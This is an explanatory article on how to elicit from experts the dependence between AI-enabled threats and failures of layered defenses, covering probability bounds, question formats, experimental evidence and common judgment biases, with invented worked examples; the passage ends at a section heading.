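# Estimating from expert judgment how AI threats and defense failures depend on each other

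## What does it mean for threats and defense failures to depend on each other?

Dependence elicitation is the practice of asking experts how much one uncertain event changes the chance of another, and turning their answers into probabilities for a risk calculation. Analysts of nuclear plants and other hazardous technology use it when they have no past events to count. People planning for advanced AI have the same need. Governments and AI companies prepare for several AI-enabled threats, such as automated cyberattacks and help with building biological weapons, and use several protective measures against each one. How much safety these measures provide together depends on whether they tend to fail on the same occasions. Responders also face more strain if the threats tend to arrive together.

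### Two defenses

In an example with invented numbers, a company guards an AI model against misuse in two ways: it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs a separate filter over the model's answers. A defense failure is the event that a protective measure does not stop its threat. Each defense fails against a determined attacker with probability 0.1. If a failure of the refusal training doesn't change the probability that the filter fails, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of attacks. But if attacks that get past the training also get past the filter half the time, both fail in 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of attacks, five times as often.

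The marginal probability is the probability of one event taken alone, which in the example is 0.1 for the failure of each defense. The conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, here 0.5 for the filter failing once the training has failed. The joint probability is the probability that both events happen. It equals the marginal probability of one event times the conditional probability of the other given the first, here 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

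| If the training fails, the filter fails with probability | Both fail with probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 (independence) | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

The marginal probabilities alone allow any joint probability from the top of the table to the bottom. The two defenses cannot fail together more often than either one fails, so the ceiling is 0.1. The floor is zero because the filter might catch every attack that gets past the training. For any two events with probabilities p and q, the joint probability lies between the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 and the smaller of p and q. These limits are implicit in George Boole's work of the 1850s, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. Adding defenses widens the gap between the ceiling and the product of the failure rates. With a third defense that also fails one time in ten, the product is 0.001 while the ceiling stays at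 0.1, a hundred times higher.

Two uncertain things are dependent, for a given person, if learning about one changes that person's probability for the other. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, treats dependence as a property of an expert's belief about the quantities, so two experts who know different things can disagree about it without either making a mistake. For example, an engineer who knows that a filter learned from the same examples as the model will expect them to fail together, while a colleague who doesn't know this may have no reason to.

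Dependence in this sense also runs both ways. If learning that the training failed raises the probability that the filter fails, then learning that the filter failed raises the probability that the training fails, regardless of whether either failure causes the other. Often neither does, and both have a common cause, a single condition that makes several threats or defense failures more likely at once.

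### Why an ordinary correlation misleads for rare events

The ordinary correlation coefficient summarizes dependence in one number, from −1 to 1, that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) uses counterexamples to show that some common beliefs about correlation are false. It traces these errors to assuming that what holds for the normal distribution and related distributions also holds for others. Rare yes/no events are well outside that family, so those beliefs may not hold for them.

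The correlation between two events can be calculated by scoring each as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If the events have probabilities p and q, the correlation is their joint probability minus pq, divided by the square root of p(1 − p)q(1 − q). For given p and q, the joint probability has a maximum and a minimum, so the correlation does too. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (Azzone, Bechi and Sbaiz, 2026) derives both limits for a study of heat extremes and notes that a correlation of 1 is possible only when the two events have equal probabilities.

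If a defense fails with probability 0.1 and its backup fails with probability 0.01, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.01. The numerator of the correlation is this joint probability minus the product of the two individual probabilities, 0.001, so it is between −0.001 and 0.009. The denominator is about 0.0298, so the correlation must be between about −0.03 and 0.30.

A correlation of 0.30 here means that the backup fails only when the first defense has also failed, so both fail ten times as often as multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Most readers would take 0.30 for a mild association. An expert who senses how tight the link is and answers 0.6 has given a value that is impossible with these two failure probabilities. That answer breaks coherence, the requirement that a set of stated probabilities can all be true together. If the two defenses never failed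 together, the correlation would be −0.03, which looks like almost no association.

Rank correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the ordering of one quantity follows the ordering of another. It suits quantities with many possible values, such as the days two companies take to repair a software flaw. For these, as Werner and colleagues note, its meaning does not depend on how each quantity is distributed on its own. Yes/no events, however, have only two ranks, so almost every observation ties with almost every other. *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020) gives a version of rank correlation for such events that can reach at most 0.75, and only when both events have probability one half. For failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, its formula gives a maximum of 0.027, which is even less useful than the maximum of 0.30 for ordinary correlation.

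One fix is to report where a correlation sits between its lowest and highest possible values, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Multivariate distributions with fixed marginals and correlations* (Huber and Marić, 2013) uses this measure. For two rare failures, it equals the probability that the more common failure happens, given that the rarer one has. So for yes/no events, an analyst may as well use that conditional probability from the start.

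### Three things an expert may be asked about

An expert who hears "how dependent are these?" could be facing any of three questions, and the answers affect a plan differently.

**Dependence between threats** concerns whether different attacks, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack and an AI-assisted biological attack, tend to happen in the same year. Theft of one capable model could make both more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a probability of 0.1 a year. If they are independent, the probability of at least one is 0.19 and the probability of both is 0.01. If they only happen together, both probabilities are 0.10. The expected number of attacks is 0.2 a year in either case. Stronger dependence therefore means fewer years with any attack but more years with both. Whether that is better or worse overall depends on how well responders could cope with two emergencies at once.

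**Dependence between defense failures** has no such upside when a threat must get past every layer to do harm. If each layer's overall failure rate stays the same, anything that makes the layers more likely to fail together helps the attacker. The attacker's own steps can also be linked. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, observes that AI capabilities tend to be correlated, so a model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for keeping it hidden. An attack that needs both steps then has a higher chance of success than the product of the two steps' success rates.

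**Dependence between a threat's arrival and a defense's failure** is the easiest to overlook, partly because "failure" needs a careful definition. A defense cannot fail to stop an attack that never comes, so failure here has to mean that the defense would not stop an attack if one came now. Suppose (invented numbers again) that an attack comes in a given month with probability 0.2 and that the defense is in a failed state a tenth of the time. Multiplying these gives a 0.02 probability of a successful attack. But if attackers watch for weakness and time their attacks so that the defense is down in four out of ten, the probability is 0.08, a difference that tests on randomly chosen days would not reveal.

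For one threat and two defenses, the probability of harm is the probability that the threat arrives, times the probability that the first defense fails given the threat, times the probability that the second fails given the threat and the first failure. An analyst who uses each defense's marginal failure probability, 0.1, for the last two factors assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the threat doesn't change the probability of the first failure and that the threat and first failure together don't change the probability of the second.

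### Dependence in the world and dependence in what people know

Two defenses can be dependent in the world because they share a weakness, such as reliance on the same supplier, underlying model, or overworked team. Even without such a link, they can be dependent in an expert's judgment because the expert is unsure of a fact relevant to both.

The pace of AI progress can make defense failures depend on each other because it affects several defenses at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of two defenses fails with probability 0.18 if progress is fast and 0.02 if it is slow, and at either pace the failures are independent. Each defense then has an overall failure probability of 0.1. The probability that both fail is the average of 0.18 × 0.18 and 0.02 × 0.02, which is 0.0164, whereas it would be 0.01 if the failures were independent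 overall. It is higher because a first failure is evidence that progress is fast. That failure raises the probability of fast progress from 0.5 to 0.9, and so raises the probability of a second failure from 0.1 to 0.164. With three such defenses, the probability that all fail is nearly three times what it would be under independence.

Nuclear risk analysts have long kept these apart. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, separates the randomness of the events in a risk model from uncertainty about how to formulate the model. When one gap in knowledge affects several estimates, analysts call this "state-of-knowledge correlation", which EPRI, the research institute of the American electric power industry, treats as equivalent to the NRC's "epistemic correlation". In a standard example, the failure rate for all components of one type is estimated from the same data, so if the estimate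 is too low for one component, it is too low for all of them.

The distinction matters because each source of dependence needs its own remedy. Buying the second filter from another supplier can make the filters less likely to share a flaw, while better forecasting might reduce ignorance about the pace of AI. The distinction also affects how questions should be worded. An expert who assumes fast progress can honestly report independence, while another who averages over fast and slow progress reports dependence. Pooling their answers would combine responses to two different questions.

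Dependence that comes from a shared cause is not always distinct from dependence that comes from a shared unknown. Azzone and colleagues found that months of extreme heat on six continents all correlate positively, with coefficients up to 0.48, and they attribute this to global warming as a common cause. Warming is a real physical cause, but part of the correlation arises because heat extremes became more frequent everywhere between 1940 and 2025, and someone who knows the decade has already taken that part into account. The pace of AI progress is likewise both a cause of many threats and, for now, an unknown.

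### Why there is no record to count from

Azzone and colleagues could compute their correlations because they had more than a thousand months of temperatures for every continent. AI risk has no comparable data. Jackson and colleagues write that the catastrophes their field tries to anticipate have not occurred, and that the near misses that might substitute for them are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, where incidents are common, the widely used trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record what AI contributed.

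Existing records also go out of date. Defenders add new measures, attackers change tactics in response, and the AI systems on both sides keep improving, so last year's joint failures may be a poor guide to next year's. Joint failures take longer to observe than single ones. A hundred test attacks on one defense with a failure rate of 0.1 would produce about ten failures, enough for a rough estimate, but a hundred attacks on two independent defenses that each have that rate would produce about one joint failure. Testers should run thousands of trials where they can, as with a pair of software filters, but nobody can run trials of whether two hostile groups will strike in the same year.

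Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. They also give the best argument for leaving some dependencies out. A model with five inputs has ten pairs, a model with ten has forty-five, and an estimate of dependence can be too uncertain to be worth including. These are reasons to build small models and ask experts about the pairs that matter most. Independence is still not a safe default, because assuming it means estimating the dependence as zero.

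Nuclear engineers once faced a similar problem. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had to assess accident risks without an accident record, so it used expert opinion in a semi-formal way that many people distrusted. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, recount that its results looked prescient after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that later nuclear studies questioned experts far more formally.

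Structured expert judgment is a documented procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities from several experts. An analyst prepares the questions and trains the experts, a facilitator runs the session, and the experts answer but are not responsible for the decision that follows. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), they estimate privately, discuss their reasons and estimate privately again, and the analyst averages the results. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgments but then asks the group to agree on what an impartial observer of the discussion would believe. Cooke's Classical Model does not require agreement and weights experts by their scores on questions whose answers the analyst knows. These protocols were developed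 mainly for single quantities, and Werner and colleagues found much less research on asking about several quantities jointly. They also warn that when little is known about a subject, a session can capture the experts' beliefs quite faithfully and still produce unreliable numbers.

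## Which questions about dependence do people answer best?

A protocol such as Delphi or IDEA specifies who answers and in what order, but the analyst still has to word the question. An expert can express the same belief about two linked events as a correlation, a probability or a phrase like "strongly related", and some of these forms produce more accurate answers than others. Researchers have proposed at least seven forms of question and compared several in experiments, mostly with students.

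### Seven ways to ask

Suppose a planner wants to know how hospitals' and banks' financial losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks next year depend on each other. The expert first gives a median for each loss, a value that the loss is as likely to exceed as to fall below. The analyst can then ask about the link in any of the ways in the table below. The third column shows how an expert who thinks the losses are independent would answer. The fourth shows, with invented numbers, how an expert who believes in a moderately strong positive link would answer.

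| Form | Question | Answer if independent | Answer if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correlation | What is the rank correlation between hospital losses and bank losses? | 0 | 0.57 |
| Conditional probability | Suppose bank losses turn out above your median. What is the probability that hospital losses are above your median too? | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Joint probability | What is the probability that both losses are above your medians? | 0.25 | 0.35 |
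| Quadrant probability | What is the probability that both losses are above your medians or both are below? | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Concordance probability | Imagine two independent versions of next year, A and B. If bank losses are lower in A than in B, what is the probability that hospital losses are lower in A too? | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Conditional quantile | Suppose bank losses turn out at the 90th percentile of your distribution. At what percentile do you expect hospital losses? | 50th | 73rd |
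| Verbal scale | How strong is the relationship, from 1 (very strong negative) through 4 (none) to 7 (very strong positive)? | 4 | 6 |

Werner and colleagues describe all of these forms in their review, and most of the questions in the table adapt their wording. The concordance question follows an older paper, Clemen and Reilly's *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (1999). In their example, the expert learns which of two randomly chosen men is lighter and gives the probability that the same man is also shorter. The review's wording of the question mistakenly compares the two quantities with each other, which in this example would mean checking whether a man's height is greater than his weight. The formula below it does compare one man with the other, so only the wording seems to be wrong.

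The quadrant question is the least familiar of the seven. The statistician William Kruskal called the quadrant probability "perhaps the simplest measure of association" in 1958, and Werner and colleagues think it should be used more. The expert doesn't need to imagine a condition or a second draw, and the answer can be any value from 0 to 1.

### From an answer to a correlation

Many risk models need correlations as inputs, and researchers need a common scale to compare the different forms of question. Most conversions from answers to correlations depend on an assumption about the copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into one joint distribution and describes all the dependence between the variables. Researchers usually assume the normal copula, which has the same pattern of dependence as the two-dimensional normal distribution but allows each loss to keep whatever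 distribution the expert gave it.

Under a normal copula, if one loss has probability p of exceeding its median when the other exceeds its own, their correlation is sin(π(p − 0.5)). For p = 0.7, this is about 0.59, which is the ordinary correlation between two normal quantities with this pattern of dependence. The table gives the rank correlation, which is slightly lower at 0.57, because it doesn't change with the distributions of the losses.

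The joint and quadrant probabilities can both be converted to the conditional probability. Bank losses exceed their median half the time, so the conditional probability is twice the joint probability, and a joint probability of 0.35 gives a conditional probability of 0.7. The two losses are as likely to both be below their medians as to both be above them, so the quadrant probability equals the conditional probability. Both relations hold for any copula if the losses have continuous distributions.

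Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, equals twice the concordance probability minus 1, whatever the copula. With a concordance probability of 0.7, tau is 0.4. Assuming a normal copula then gives a correlation of sin(π × 0.4 / 2), which is again 0.59. If an expert's beliefs follow a different copula, their answers to the concordance and conditional questions could convert to different correlations under this assumption without being inconsistent.

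To convert a conditional quantile answer to a rank correlation, the analyst divides the answer's distance from 50 by the given percentile's distance from 50. Clemen and Reilly use the example of a man at the 70th percentile for height. If the expert expects him to be at the 60th percentile for weight, the rank correlation is 10/20, or 0.5. The conversion assumes that the expected percentile of one quantity changes linearly with the percentile of the other. Experts must also understand regression toward the mean, the tendency of the second quantity to be less extreme than the first. An expert who answers "the 80th percentile" implies a correlation of 1.5, which is impossible.

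The convention for converting a rating on the verbal scale to a rank correlation is to subtract 4 and divide by 3, so a 5 becomes 0.33, a 6 becomes 0.67 and a 7 becomes 1. This treats "very strong" dependence as perfect, which few people mean by it, and an expert who wants to say 0.5 has no rating to choose. Human reliability analysts also use verbal levels of dependence, but convert them into conditional probabilities of failure.

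These conversions assume a normal copula. Without that assumption, a conditional probability of 0.7 above the median is compatible with any rank correlation from about −0.49 to 0.96. The lowest value requires a contrived pattern that hardly any expert would believe, in which the two losses are usually on the same side of their medians but move in opposite directions on each side. Still, a single answer about medians gives little information about the rest of the distribution, so the usual advice is to ask about several thresholds.

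The conversions also magnify small errors. If an expert believes that the losses are independent but answers the conditional question with 0.55 instead of 0.5, the implied correlation is 0.16. The same error of 0.05 in the joint probability, from 0.25 to 0.30, implies a correlation of 0.31. The effect is larger because the conditional probability can range from 0 to 1, but the joint probability can't exceed 0.5, since each loss exceeds its median only half the time.

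### One-off events and populations

Concordance is a natural question about men's heights and weights because there are many men to compare. It is awkward when there aren't many cases to compare, as in Clemen and Reilly's example of the number of tree frogs in an endangered species and the temperature of their environment. Only one such population of frogs may exist, so the expert has to imagine two, each with its own size and temperature. Clemen and Reilly conclude that the method may be less useful for one-time events, such as an extinction or global warming. The question in the table has the same problem because it asks the expert to imagine two versions of next year.

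Using countries as the population would give experts a question that is easier to picture, but a different one. They would estimate the probability that country A loses less than country B to attacks on hospitals, given that it loses less to attacks on banks. Large countries with many computer networks probably lose more in both sectors. Concordance across countries could therefore be high even if a country's hospitals were no more or less likely to have a bad year when its banks did.

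Defense failures offer better populations to draw from. A company that tests its model with thousands of attack prompts can ask experts how likely the filter is to stop prompt A less often than prompt B, given that refusal training stops A less often. The prompts come from a real set, and the company can check the answer by running the tests.

Conditional, joint and quadrant probabilities and conditional quantiles make sense for a one-off quantity such as next year's losses, because the expert only has to picture one future. An expert can also give a correlation or a verbal rating, but it is less clear what would make such an answer right or wrong.

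Many AI threats are yes/no events, which have no useful median, so fewer of these questions work for them. The conditional and joint questions still work if the analyst drops the medians. The conditional question becomes "If an AI-assisted biological attack happens next year, what is the probability that an AI-enabled attack on a power grid happens too?" The quadrant question becomes "What is the probability that both happen or neither does?", and the answer barely changes with dependence when the events are rare. For two events with probability 0.1 each, it is 0.8 if they never happen together, 0.82 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. A directly estimated correlation has a hidden ceiling, which can be far below 1 when the events have different probabilities.

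### What the experiments found

Clemen and Reilly ran a pilot study in November 1997 with 58 business students, 30 of them MBA students. After practicing on height and weight, the students answered three forms of question about monthly stock market returns. They saw the distribution of each return but no scatterplots of pairs. The researchers converted the answers to rank correlations and compared them with correlations from 20 years of data.

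| Pair of monthly returns | Actual correlation | Average answer, direct | Average answer, concordance | Average answer, conditional quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chrysler and a car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly (a drug company) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average error of a single answer | | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

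As a group, the students put the pairs in the right order with every form of question. Individual students were much less accurate than the group averages. For Chrysler and Eli Lilly, the average direct answer was only 0.08 too high, but the typical student was off by 0.32. Answering 0.74 for all three pairs would have given an average error of 0.26, about the same as the students', although that number could only have been chosen in hindsight. The students, who had all met the idea of correlation before, found estimating it directly somewhat easier, rating the difficulty at 3.0 on a seven-point scale against about 3.8 for the other two forms.

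Werner and colleagues list this pilot among the studies in which direct correlation was more accurate than other forms. Its numbers don't support that, and Clemen and Reilly didn't claim that any method was better.

The main evidence for direct correlation comes from *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), which compared six methods in two experiments. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some basic statistical training, and the pairs again included height and weight, and stocks and stock indices. Direct correlation was the most accurate method. It also varied least from person to person and avoided the mathematically impossible answers that some other methods produced, and participants found it easier. Joint probability was the least accurate, and its converted answers often fell outside the possible range. Conditional probability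 ranked fourth for accuracy and was among the worst for coherence. Concordance and the verbal scale both did reasonably well.

Clemen and colleagues also found that training in a method and experience with the quantities helped somewhat. When one person used several methods, averaging that person's answers could improve accuracy further. Choosing a single best method is therefore less important, and an analyst who has time can ask two different questions about an important pair.

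A 2010 experiment by Revie, Bedford and Walls is harder to interpret because Werner and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of it in their review. Revie, Bedford and Walls compared five techniques, using the life expectancies of men and women in the same country, the heights and weights of male students, and the times between vehicle failures. Werner and colleagues first report that a technique called direct calculation was the most accurate and produced no incoherent answers. Elsewhere they cite the experiment as evidence that direct correlation works better than other forms. In the first account, which is more detailed, direct correlation performed about as well as a technique in which people revise their best estimate of one quantity after learning the other.

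In direct calculation, the analyst works out the correlation from the expert's other answers instead of asking for it. The analyst asks how much the expert's best estimate of one quantity would change if the other were higher, and how wide the remaining uncertainty would be if the other were known exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert would raise the estimate of hospital losses by $4 million for every extra $10 million of bank losses, a slope of 0.4. If the expert's earlier answers imply standard deviations of $20 million for bank losses and $12 million for hospital losses, the correlation is 0.4 × 20/12, or about 0.67. The analyst can check this against the answer to the second question, because a correlation of 0.67 means that knowing bank losses exactly should cut the standard deviation of hospital losses from $12 million to about $9 million. If the expert gives a much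 wider or narrower range, the answers are inconsistent and one of them needs to be reconsidered.

The worst technique in that experiment asked people only how much more certain they would be about one quantity after learning the other. They gave incoherent answers, and their answers implied zero or negative correlations far more often than with the other techniques, even though every real correlation was positive. Most people can say which way news should move an estimate, but judging how much it should narrow their uncertainty seems to be harder.

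### The air-pollution experiment

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested a harder task, in which several causes act on one outcome. Their 14 participants were nine graduate students with statistical training and five researchers. The subject was air pollution in Alabama, specifically how monthly sulfur dioxide emissions from power stations in five zones relate to the concentration of fine particles at a monitoring site. One version of the model came from real data. For the other, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues changed the strength of the correlations and made one of them negative.

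The participants answered two forms of question. In one, they estimated the rank correlation between one zone's emissions and the particle level, then the ratio of each other zone's correlation to the first. In the other, they estimated conditional probabilities as counts. They first estimated how many of the samples with one zone's emissions at or above their median also had a particle level at or above its median. Later questions added zones to the condition until it included all five. Each group of seven answered one form for the real model and the other form for the altered one.

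| Model | Form of question | Average error in each correlation | Average distance from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Correlation and ratios | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Real | Conditional probabilities | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Altered | Correlation and ratios | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Altered | Conditional probabilities | 0.49 | 0.69 |

In the third column, correlation and ratios did better only for the real model, where the difference from the other three cases was statistically significant. The group that produced this result wasn't simply the better group, since its average error was 0.49 when it used conditional probabilities on the altered model. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues point out that the real model made more physical sense. Plausibly, people who state a correlation draw on what they know about the subject, which helps as long as the world behaves as they expect. If so, asking for correlations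 would help less with AI threats, where experts have little reason to trust their expectations.

The last column shows how far each participant's full set of correlations was from the true set, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The four cases did not differ significantly on this measure. Correlation and ratios on the real model produced the three closest matches in the experiment, at 0.13, 0.25 and 0.29, but also two of the most distant, at 0.88 and 0.91. With seven people in each group, the results of a couple of participants can change which method looks better.

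Skill at estimating single quantities did not carry over to dependence. One participant was by far the best calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities came closest to how often things happened. The same person's account of the dependence was the second worst in the group for the real model and the worst for the altered one.

### How far the results carry over to AI threats

The people in these experiments were mostly students, and few knew the quantities from their work. In the 1997 pilot, only 14 of the 58 had experience in the securities industry. Experts might do better, since they know more about their subject and Clemen and colleagues found that experience helps somewhat. But they may know less about statistics, and the good results for direct correlation came from people who had studied correlation. A machine-learning researcher probably has a feel for a correlation of 0.6,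 while a specialist in biological weapons or international relations may not.

Familiarity with the quantities also helps, and people don't have it with AI threats. Everyone has seen thousands of people and noticed that taller ones tend to be heavier. Weather forecasters get frequent feedback on their correlation judgments, and evidence from them suggests that people can learn to make such judgments well. No one gets that kind of feedback on whether AI-enabled attacks tend to arrive together. Werner and colleagues therefore treat the apparent ease of learning statistical forms as a signal rather than a strong conclusion, partly because researchers have often tested these forms only on simple examples.

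An error of 0.25 in a correlation may also matter more for AI threats than it did in researchers' chosen examples. Clemen and Reilly tested errors of that size in an invented decision about whether a small airline should buy a used aircraft. They raised or lowered four correlations by 0.25 in every combination and dropped the few combinations that were incoherent. In half of the remaining cases, average profit stayed within 7 percent of its original value and the standard deviation of profit within 13 percent. The effect is larger for two defenses that rarely fail. If each fails with probability 0.1 and the correlation between the failures is 0.25, both fail with probability 0.0325. Lowering the correlation by 0.25 changes that probability to 0.01, and raising it by 0.25 changes it to 0.055, so two experts making ordinary mistakes could give risk estimates that differ more than fivefold.

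### The case against asking for a correlation

Some statisticians object on principle to asking experts for a correlation directly. Joseph Kadane and Lara Wolfson argued in 1998 that experts should only judge quantities that someone could observe, and nobody observes a correlation. Kruskal had made a related point forty years earlier. He thought that a rank correlation has a clear meaning in terms of repeated draws, but that an expert may have to imagine an infinite population to use it.

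Direct correlation did well in experiments, and its supporters can reply that a method's record matters more than its philosophy. But an experiment can only score people on correlations that the researcher already knows, so it has to use quantities with many recorded cases, such as men's weights or 20 years of stock returns. For these, a correlation summarizes data that anyone could collect. The objection is strongest for one-off events, which the experiments left out. Next year's losses from cyberattacks, for example, will supply only one pair of numbers, which is too few to calculate a correlation.

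A conditional probability is easier to check against outcomes, but only when its condition occurs. If bank losses exceed the expert's median next year, an analyst can see whether hospital losses also exceed the expert's median for them. One outcome proves little, but over many such questions the analyst can check whether events given probabilities near 0.7 happen about 70 percent of the time. If bank losses stay below the median, the answer can't be checked, which will be the usual result for questions conditioned on rare threats.

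Researchers disagree even about how well people can judge a correlation from a scatterplot. Clemen and Reilly cite a 1982 study by Gokhale and Press as showing that people with statistical training do this reasonably well. Werner and colleagues cite the same study as finding that even trained statisticians struggle with it.

Werner and colleagues found that analysts in published case studies favored conditional probabilities, often because their models needed them as inputs. Large studies of nuclear accidents in Europe and the United States also used them, and their experts became familiar with the format. Asking for exactly what the model needs also avoids converting the answers, which requires an assumption about the copula.

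For continuous quantities, Clemen and Reilly recommend using one form of question to check another. The analyst works out the concordance probability implied by the expert's correlation and asks whether it matches what the expert had in mind. A conditional probability works just as well for this check, and works better for a one-off quantity. If an expert gives a correlation of about 0.6, the analyst can explain that this implies roughly a 70 percent chance of high hospital losses in a year of high bank losses, and the expert can revise the correlation if that sounds wrong.

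For yes/no threats, it is better to start with the conditional probability, even though it performed only moderately well in the experiments. Those results come from continuous quantities, where the researchers had to convert each answer into a correlation before scoring it. With yes/no events, the conditional probability can be used directly in the calculation.

People's conditional probabilities can be incoherent, but Moskowitz and Sarin found in 1983 that people gave much more coherent ones when they could see a table of the joint probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert gives a probability of 0.2 for a major AI-enabled cyberattack next year, 0.05 for an AI-assisted biological attack, and 0.6 for the cyberattack if the biological attack happens. These three answers determine all four joint probabilities in the table.

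| | Biological attack | No biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattack** | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| **No cyberattack** | 0.02 | 0.78 |

The table also determines the answer to the reverse question. If the cyberattack happens, the probability of the biological attack is 0.03/0.2, or 0.15. An expert who had said 0.4 would see that at least one of the four numbers has to change.

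## In which directions do these judgments go wrong?

An expert can use a table of joint probabilities to see that two answers conflict, but not which one is wrong, and consistent answers may still be far from the truth. Psychologists have found several mistakes that people regularly make when judging dependence, most of which Werner and colleagues describe in their review. The table below applies these findings to AI. Its last column is inference, because the experiments were about other subjects, such as medical symptoms and eye color.

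| Mistake | What the expert does | Likely effect on the estimated chance of a joint AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Illusory correlation | Sees a link between unrelated events | Too high |
| Counting only joint occurrences | Forgets the times when one event happened alone or neither did | Too high |
| Too little regression | Expects an extreme value of one quantity to come with an equally extreme value of another | Too high |
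| Conservatism | Changes a probability too little after new evidence | Too low |
| Confused conditional | Gives the probability of B given A when asked for A given B | Too high if A is the rarer event, too low if B is |
| Neglect of other causes | Predicts an effect from one cause as if nothing else could produce it | Too low |
| Conjunction fallacy | Rates two events together as more likely than one of them | Too high |
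| Neglect of a shared source | Treats evidence from one source as if it came from several | Either |
| Too little explaining away | Still suspects one cause after another has accounted for the failure | Too high |

### Links that aren't there

Illusory correlation means seeing a link between unrelated events, or a stronger link than actually exists. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes the experiments that made it famous. In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians what they could infer from patients' drawings of people. Of the clinicians, 91 percent said unusual eyes were a sign of suspiciousness and 82 percent said a large head was a sign of intelligence, although many earlier studies had found no such links. The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with randomly assigned statements about the person who drew it. The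 students reported the same links as the clinicians. In 1969 the Chapmans got the same result with inkblot tests, using materials in which the true correlation was zero.

The percentages give the share of people who saw a link. They don't measure how strong those people thought the link was, so an analyst can't use them to correct an expert's correlation.

People who know the subject make these errors too. When Dowling and Graham repeated the experiment in 1976 with a personality questionnaire, undergraduates saw false links for six of ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine. In *School psychologists' diagnoses of learning disabilities* (1995), nationally certified school psychologists received case files that mixed relevant and irrelevant information, and they tended to base their diagnoses on false beliefs.

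People also remember the occasions when two things happened together better than the others. Suppose a bank's security team looks back over 100 months. Phishing campaigns and voice-cloning scams both occurred in 16 months, each occurred alone in 24, and neither occurred in 36. Each therefore occurred in 40 months, and if the two were independent, we would expect both in 16 months (0.4 × 0.4 × 100), which matches the record. A team that remembers mainly those 16 months may still conclude that the two tend to occur together.

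Giving joint occurrences extra weight is partly justified. Mandel and Lehman pointed out in 1998 that when two events are rare, seeing both is more informative than seeing neither. Joint AI failures are rare, so experts should pay attention to them, as long as they also ask how often one defense failed while the other held.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) found that people allow too little for regression toward the mean, so their predictions of one quantity from another are too extreme. Yet Edwards (1965) and DuCharme (1970) found that people who revise a probability after new evidence often change it too little. If both findings carried over to AI, experts would overstate dependence when asked for conditional quantiles and understate it when asked for conditional probabilities. Clemen and Reilly's stock-market pilot doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because its students gave conditional quantiles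 that were too low for the two strongly correlated pairs.

### Leaks before attacks and attacks after leaks

An expert asked for the probability of A given B may answer with the probability of B given A. David Eddy reported in 1982 that doctors confused the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray.

For an AI example with invented numbers, suppose that a powerful model leaks in a given year with probability 0.2 and that a major AI-enabled attack happens with probability 0.02. A leak precedes 60 percent of the major attacks. In 1,000 possible versions of next year, the counts would be:

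| | Major attack | No major attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leak** | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| **No leak** | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An attack follows a leak in 12 of 200 cases, or 6 percent. An expert who answers 60 percent makes the joint probability of a leak and an attack ten times too high, at 0.12 instead of 0.012. Some of the attacks in the 6 percent would have happened without the leak, since 1 percent of the years without a leak also have an attack.

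A coherence check would catch this error, because attacks can't accompany leaks in 12 percent of years if they happen in only 2 percent. But it would miss the same error if attacks had a probability of 0.15 and a leak still preceded 60 percent of them. The correct answer would then be 0.45, but a mistaken answer of 0.6 would pass because 12 percent is less than 15 percent.

The confusion can also make joint events look too unlikely. If an expert is asked how often a leak precedes an attack and answers 6 percent, the implied joint probability is 0.0012, a tenth of the correct value. The two conditional probabilities differ by the same factor as the two marginal probabilities, so the confusion causes the largest error when one event is much rarer than the other, and no error when two defenses fail equally often.

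Psychologists have suggested that people start from whichever group comes to mind more easily, such as patients with a disease rather than people with a positive test. Attacks probably come to mind more easily than leaks, because investigators start with an attack and work backward, while a leak that led to nothing attracts little attention. If so, AI experts will mostly have learned what share of attacks follow a leak, and will be tempted to give that number when a risk model needs the share of leaks that lead to an attack.

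### Reasoning from cause to effect

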